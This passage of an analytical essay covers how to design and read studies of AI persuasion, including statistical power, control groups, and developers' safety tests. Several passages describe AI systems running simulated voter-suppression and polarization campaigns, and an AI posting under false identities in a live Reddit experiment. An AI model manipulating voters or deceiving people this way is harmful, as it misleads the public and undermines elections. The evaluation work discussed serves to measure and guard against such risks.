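Tadepalli treats the midterm results as the most compelling evidence. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that. If the ads had changed many minds, Tadepalli argues, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

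The argument has several problems. An AI-generated video is still an advertisement, and viewers can't reply to it. Republicans would presumably have spent much of the money on conventional advertisements otherwise, so the result depends on whether the AI-generated ones were better than those would have been, which is a relative effect. The experiments on AI conversation provide no evidence on that question.

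Polls also record persuasion. If advertisements in September won over some voters, those voters would tell pollsters so in October, and the final polls would be no less accurate. Only persuasion after the last polls could create a gap between the polls and the result, and a four-point polling error could easily hide it. Suppose late AI persuasion helped Republicans by half a point, while pollsters missed Democratic voters for unrelated reasons. The polls would have underestimated Democrats by 4.5 points without the AI and by four points with it, and nobody could tell from the results which had happened.

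Comparing campaigns that used AI with campaigns that didn't is no more reliable. Parsi used AI texts in a race he was very likely to lose, so a defeat would be weak evidence about the texts' effect. In Wisconsin, the candidate whom the AI assistant supported won by a wide margin, but only about 10,000 people replied, so most of her lead must have come from other causes.

The results make very large effects unlikely. If one party could use AI to move the whole electorate by ten points, an election in which it did nearly all the AI spending should look different from this one. The exposure model predicts effects of a few tenths of a point, which would be too small to see in the results.

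Even a randomized experiment would have trouble detecting effects this small. To have an 80% chance of finding the 0.2-point effect of campaign texts, researchers would need survey answers from almost 600,000 people, half of whom had received no texts. Adjusting for earlier ratings that correlated at 0.9 with the later ones would reduce this to about 110,000, which is still more than took part in the largest study of AI conversation.

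## How to design and read a study of AI persuasion

Suppose a research team can recruit 4,000 people in Britain and wants to know whether AI persuades better than trained human persuaders. A mistake in any of the team's decisions, from the wording of its claim to the interval it publishes, can make the result misleading. Readers can check the same decisions in a finished study.

### The claim and the groups

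"AI is more persuasive than humans" is too vague to test. The team could instead claim that, in ten-minute text conversations about British policies, current AI models change stated opinions more than paid, trained persuaders do. If it leaves out those conditions, readers will apply the result to doorstep canvassing or presidential elections. Druckman asks persuasion researchers to state which actors, treatments, outcomes and settings they are studying, and which of these they hold constant. He lists published conclusions that seem to contradict each other, such as one that campaigns are persuasive and another that sizeable campaign effects are very unlikely. These conclusions all come from good studies, but of different situations.

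This is a relative claim, so testing it requires only an AI group and a human group. Without a control group, though, a 5-point lead would look the same whether the human persuaders had moved people by 8 points or not at all. The team could put 1,600 people in each of the two persuasion groups and have the other 800 chat with an AI about holidays as a control. If the control group read arguments instead, as in Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation, the absolute effects would come out too small.

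### Issues, sides, prompts and models

How a study chooses its issues affects how broadly its results apply. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the debaters voted for the ten positions they expected to argue best. This favored the humans, but it made the positions a sample of what debaters like to argue. Drawing issues at random from a long list, such as recent votes in Parliament, would support a broader claim.

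The team should also assign the side of each issue at random. If every message argued the liberal side, AI could look more persuasive than it generally is, because the model was good at liberal arguments or the survey panel had liberal sympathies. The team should likewise randomize among several prompts and models. A study with one prompt and one model measures only that combination, but the team might publish the result as a finding about AI in general.

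### Human persuaders

The human persuaders need comparable incentives and time to prepare, or the team must at least report how these differed. Otherwise, AI could do better simply because the humans had no reason to try.

Length and speed are harder to handle, because they are part of what AI offers. A study of whether AI can replace campaign staff should not limit how much or how fast the AI writes, but a study of argument quality should set the same limits for the AI and the human persuaders. Researchers who don't decide beforehand which claim they are testing may attribute an advantage to the AI's reasoning when it came from writing five times as much.

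In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, participants assigned to a human were less likely to get a conversation, because they had to wait for a persuader to be free. This did not seem to affect AI's lead. Between 3.5% and 5% of people who got a partner never gave a final answer, and in two of the four experiments this happened more often with human partners.

Hackenburg and colleagues dealt with the dropouts by calculating Lee bounds. Without this check, an analyst could mistake a difference in who finished for a difference in persuasion. Suppose 97% of the AI group and 95% of the human group finish. The analyst recalculates the AI group's lead twice, once without the highest 2% or so of its answers and once without the lowest 2%. If the standard deviation is 30 points, each removal changes the lead by about 1.5 points, so a 5-point lead would stay above zero. The lead in Hackenburg and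 colleagues' study did too.

### Actions and follow-ups

O'Keefe found that measuring attitudes, intentions or behaviour gives similar results for how persuasive messages are relative to each other, and this also held within the 317 studies in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*. *Message Generalizations That Support Evidence-Based Persuasive Message Design* concludes that campaigns choosing between messages don't need data on behaviour.

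That advice is risky for AI conversations. In the British petition experiments, giving people facts was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. A team that wants to make a claim about action should measure an action, which requires more people. With 1,600 people per group, the margin of error for a difference in signing could be as large as ±3.5 percentage points, because researchers have no earlier signature to adjust for.

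The team also has to plan its follow-up from the start, because it needs a way to contact participants again. About 69% of participants in the policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues answered again months later. At that rate, the team would have about 1,100 people left in each persuasion group. If their later ratings correlated with their first ones at 0.8, the margin of error for AI's lead would be about ±1.5 points. That is as large as the lead Hackenburg and colleagues found after five to ten months, so 4,000 people are probably too few to study lasting differences between persuaders. If a study has no follow-up, readers are likely to assume that the immediate effect lasts.

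### The analysis

Hackenburg and colleagues' statistical model predicts each final rating from the first rating, the issue, the group and how many conversations the participant had already had. It also includes random effects for persuaders and participants, which allow for differences in how skilled persuaders are and how easily participants are moved. The study's 4,055 people took part in 16,088 policy conversations, about four each, so an analysis that treated every conversation as coming from a different person would overstate the precision of its estimates.

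The statistical model lets average agreement differ between the ten issues but treats AI's lead over humans as the same on each. Its intervals therefore apply better to those ten issues than to British policy in general. The measured lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points. Ten values from a bell curve typically span about three standard deviations, so the lead's standard deviation across issues is about 2 points, and part of that variation is chance.

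Including that variation would widen the interval for AI's lead over elite debaters from 3.1–6.1 points to roughly 2.4–6.8. AI would still be clearly ahead on average. But the prediction interval for an eleventh issue would run from about 0 to 10 points, and that interval is more useful to a campaign with a new issue. O'Keefe and Hoeken point out that a message designer ideally wants effects that are both large and consistent.

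### Four issues or 100

The team can now decide how to spread its 4,000 participants over issues. We assume that AI moves people 12 points on average compared with the control group, which is 5 points more than the human persuaders do. We also assume that the standard deviation between issues is 4 points for AI's effect, as in the earlier invented sampling example, and 2 points for its lead over humans. First and final ratings are assumed to correlate at 0.9. The table applies the earlier variance formula, adjusted for the smaller control group. Its last column gives the chance of a "significant" result when the true average is zero and the analyst ignores differences between issues.

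| Estimate | Issues | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval for a new issue | False positives if the analyst ignores issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's lead over humans, 5 points | 4 | 1.5 to 8.5 | −4.8 to 14.8 | 41% |
| AI's lead over humans, 5 points | 100 | 4.0 to 6.0 | 0.9 to 9.1 | 7% |
| AI against control, 12 points | 4 | 5.4 to 18.6 | −7.4 to 31.4 | 59% |
| AI against control, 12 points | 100 | 10.6 to 13.4 | 3.9 to 20.1 | 11% |

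With the same number of people, the team could conclude that AI will probably win on the next issue if it had tested 100 issues, but not if it had tested four. The four-issue intervals are so wide partly because four results give a poor estimate of how much issues differ. That estimate could easily be a third of the true variation, which would make the published interval misleadingly narrow.

The 100-issue design gives imprecise estimates for individual issues. Only 16 people per issue would talk with the AI and 16 with a human, so the margin of error for the lead on any single issue would be about ±9 points, compared with ±1.8 points if the study used four issues. A campaign that cares about four particular policies should test those four.

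Human persuaders also need time to prepare. A hundred persuaders could each study five of the 100 issues and hold 16 conversations, but recruiting them would be a lot of work. Twenty issues would be a good compromise, because the confidence interval for the lead would be 3.7 to 6.3 points and the prediction interval 0.6 to 9.4, nearly as narrow as with 100 issues.

### Ratings of persuasiveness

Some evaluations don't measure whether anyone changed their mind, so they avoid most of these decisions. OpenAI had models write arguments like those on r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum used in the Zurich experiment, and paid contractors to rate them. According to Linch, GPT-4o's arguments scored at about the 78th percentile of human arguments.

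You can't convert a percentile into points of persuasion unless you know how much the effects of arguments vary. The 78th percentile is about 0.77 standard deviations above average. If the effects of human arguments have a standard deviation of 2 points, an argument at that percentile moves people about 1.5 points more than an average one. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the difference is about 4 points. Both figures assume that the ratings match the arguments' real effects perfectly.

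The gap between this score and the 98th percentile that AI reached in the live Reddit experiment is weak evidence about laboratory tests, though Linch takes it as some evidence that they understate what models can do. The Reddit percentile compares the AI with individual users' overall success rates, which should vary less than the quality of single arguments. If they vary 40% as much, the same advantage that puts a model at the 78th percentile of arguments would put it at the 97th percentile of users. The live version also chose the best of 16 drafts and used false identities.

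Anthropic's 2024 study, by Durmus and colleagues, was closer to the experiments in the earlier sections because people rated their agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument. Linch reports that Claude 3 was about as persuasive as human writers. Participants read single texts, so the result can't be extended to conversations.

Health campaigns have long used ratings like the ones OpenAI collected, which researchers in that field call perceived message effectiveness. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, supports their use, reporting a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitudes after correcting for measurement error.

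O'Keefe replies in *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) that correlations of this kind cannot show whether ratings put messages in the right order. Suppose one group sees message A and another sees message B. On average, people rate A at 60 and B at 55, but their attitudes afterwards average 50 with A and 52 with B, so the message with the higher rating is the less persuasive one. Within each group, people who already like the policy will still tend to rate the message higher and report a more favourable attitude. If that produces a correlation of 0.41 within each group, the correlation over everyone is about 0.40 (with standard deviations of 25 for ratings and 30 for attitudes).

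Even a correlation of 0.41 between messages' ratings and their effects would help only modestly. The higher-rated of two messages would be the more effective one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Ratings can do better in some settings. In Blumenau and Lauderdale's experiments on British political rhetoric, judgments of 336 arguments strongly predicted their effects on other people. Ratings therefore need to be tested on a particular kind of message before researchers rely on them.

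Ratings are also a poor guide to what a persuader did. In Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment, the AI was told to explain what donations achieve. But participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven strategies the researchers asked about, with the largest leads on helping people plan their donation and building commitment step by step. The researchers suspect that people who felt convinced gave high marks for everything.

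This problem also affects meta-analyses. Two of the 12 comparisons in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* measured perceived effectiveness, which the analysts classified as an attitude.

### Simulated audiences and developers' tests

*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, by Gausen of the UK's AI Security Institute, describes five ways to evaluate AI influence: checking whether a model refuses to manipulate, having it talk with a simulated user, asking experts to attack it, studying real chat logs, and running randomized experiments on people. Gausen says the first two are the most common because developers can run them often. Neither can measure an effect on people, which depends on who they are, what they already think and how long they use the system.

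In one of the institute's experiments, 3,500 people talked with AI companions over a month. They sought more companionship from the AI while enjoying it less. Simulated users, or a single session with real people, would be unlikely to reveal this.

Using a model as the judge or audience is reasonable if researchers have checked it against people. In *The levers of political persuasion*, a model trained on real conversations chose replies that made a small model 2.3 points more persuasive to new participants. Without such a check, a simulated voter might respond to things that don't persuade real voters, and a developer could end up training a model to persuade only the simulation.

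Anthropic's main test in this area is a simulated influence campaign, described in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic gives a model the tools of an imitation social media platform and instructs it either to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting or to inflame divisions between groups. The model runs each scenario nine times, and Anthropic scores it on 70 criteria, such as posting at realistic times for its supposed location and adjusting its posts to engagement data. Most of the versions tested have reduced safety training, because the fully trained ones refuse almost immediately.

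Claude Opus 4.8 met 73% of the criteria for voter suppression and 55% for polarization, compared with 42% and 34% for the older Sonnet 4.6. These scores measure how well a model can run an operation. The foreign influence operations that attracted no audience suggest that a campaign could meet every criterion without persuading anyone.

In September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) classifies the result as inconclusive because the test seems saturated (too easy to separate strong models) and its targets are simulated. This is right, but it leaves Anthropic without a usual next step for a model that passes. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a slightly lower score on the same kind of test.

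Other tests measure whether a model is willing to persuade. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* reports that, in simulated conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 90% and 94% of the time to attempts to recruit them for influence operations. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for things like radicalization, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any request. A model could be very willing to persuade but bad at it, or it could refuse reliably until someone removes its safeguards, so developers need to test willingness and ability separately.

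Google DeepMind has gone furthest in running tests with people. In September 2025, it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a critical capability level, a level of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards (Google DeepMind, 2025). The April 2026 version still includes it (*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). Google DeepMind (2026) calls the level exploratory and says it bases its tests of models such as Gemini 3 Pro on evaluations from its experiments with 10,101 people.

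Those experiments are hard to connect to the threshold. The framework covers systematic changes in belief and behaviour that lead to severe harm, whereas the experiments measured petition signatures and small bonuses. We can't tell from a 6-point rise in signatures how close a model is to the threshold.

### Laboratory and field

Unlike simulations, laboratory experiments on people measure real changes of opinion, but they do so in an artificial situation. They also avoid the problem of scarce attention that Simon stresses. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that their 14-minute conversations would be hard to reproduce without paying people. Tadepalli goes further than Simon and treats persuasion as a test of whether AI's success on measurable tasks carries over to messier ones, concluding that so far it has not.

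The case for laboratory tests is that they isolate what a model can do. They may even understate it, because companies train their models to be helpful assistants and most experiments add only a prompt. In *Levers*, the best combination of model, prompt and persuasion training had over 1.5 times the average effect. Linch notes that practical and ethical limits make it hard to bring out a model's full ability, and that until mid-2026 published studies covered only models from 2024 and 2025.

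Those ethical limits also affect how well outsiders can check the results. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example conversations and withheld the rest, partly because transcripts labelled with how persuasive they were could help someone train a more persuasive model. Other researchers can reanalyse the ratings and the counts of claims, but they can't check most of those counts against the conversations.

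Field trials measure impact directly, but only for how people use chatbots at the time of the trial. A trial of a covertly persuasive chatbot in 2021 would have found almost no effect, because hardly anyone used chatbots. If people start asking chatbots about policy three times as often, the effect of a covert chatbot like Kalla's could roughly triple without any change in the model.

A field trial can partly overcome this limit by recording how often the topic came up and how long each exchange lasted. Researchers could then estimate the effect per conversation and update the total as habits change. Laboratory studies could also help by testing a model trained to persuade alongside the ordinary version. A safety team estimating what a malicious user could achieve next year should give more weight to the laboratory result with the trained model. A field trial is far better evidence of what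 AI did in the last election.

### Six studies compared

The table applies the same criteria to six of the studies described earlier.

| Study | Control without persuasion | Issues | AI models | Human persuaders | Real choices measured | Latest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, *Levers* | Yes | 707 | 19 | None | None | 1 month |
| Chen and colleagues, chatbots and campaign videos | Yes | 1, then 3 | 2 | On video only | None | 1 month |
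| *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, quiz | Yes | 10 questions per person | 2 | Paid for success | Quiz answers for money | Same session |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, debaters and canvassers | Yes | 10, plus one charity | 6 | 295, most with prizes | Donations | 5 to 10 months |
| Google DeepMind, manipulation | No, flip cards with arguments | Policies, investments and supplements | 1 | None | Petitions, donations and investments | Same session |
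| Kalla, covert chatbot | Yes | 1 | 1 chatbot | None | None | End of 8 weeks |

Of the six studies, *Levers* gives the best evidence about policies in general, and the experiments with debaters and canvassers give the best evidence about human persuaders. None of the six combines a large sample of issues with live human persuaders, mainly because people need time to prepare and a model doesn't. Only Kalla's study measured persuasion during ordinary use, and it covers a single policy. Repeating it with 20 policies would probably teach researchers more than another large experiment with paid conversations.
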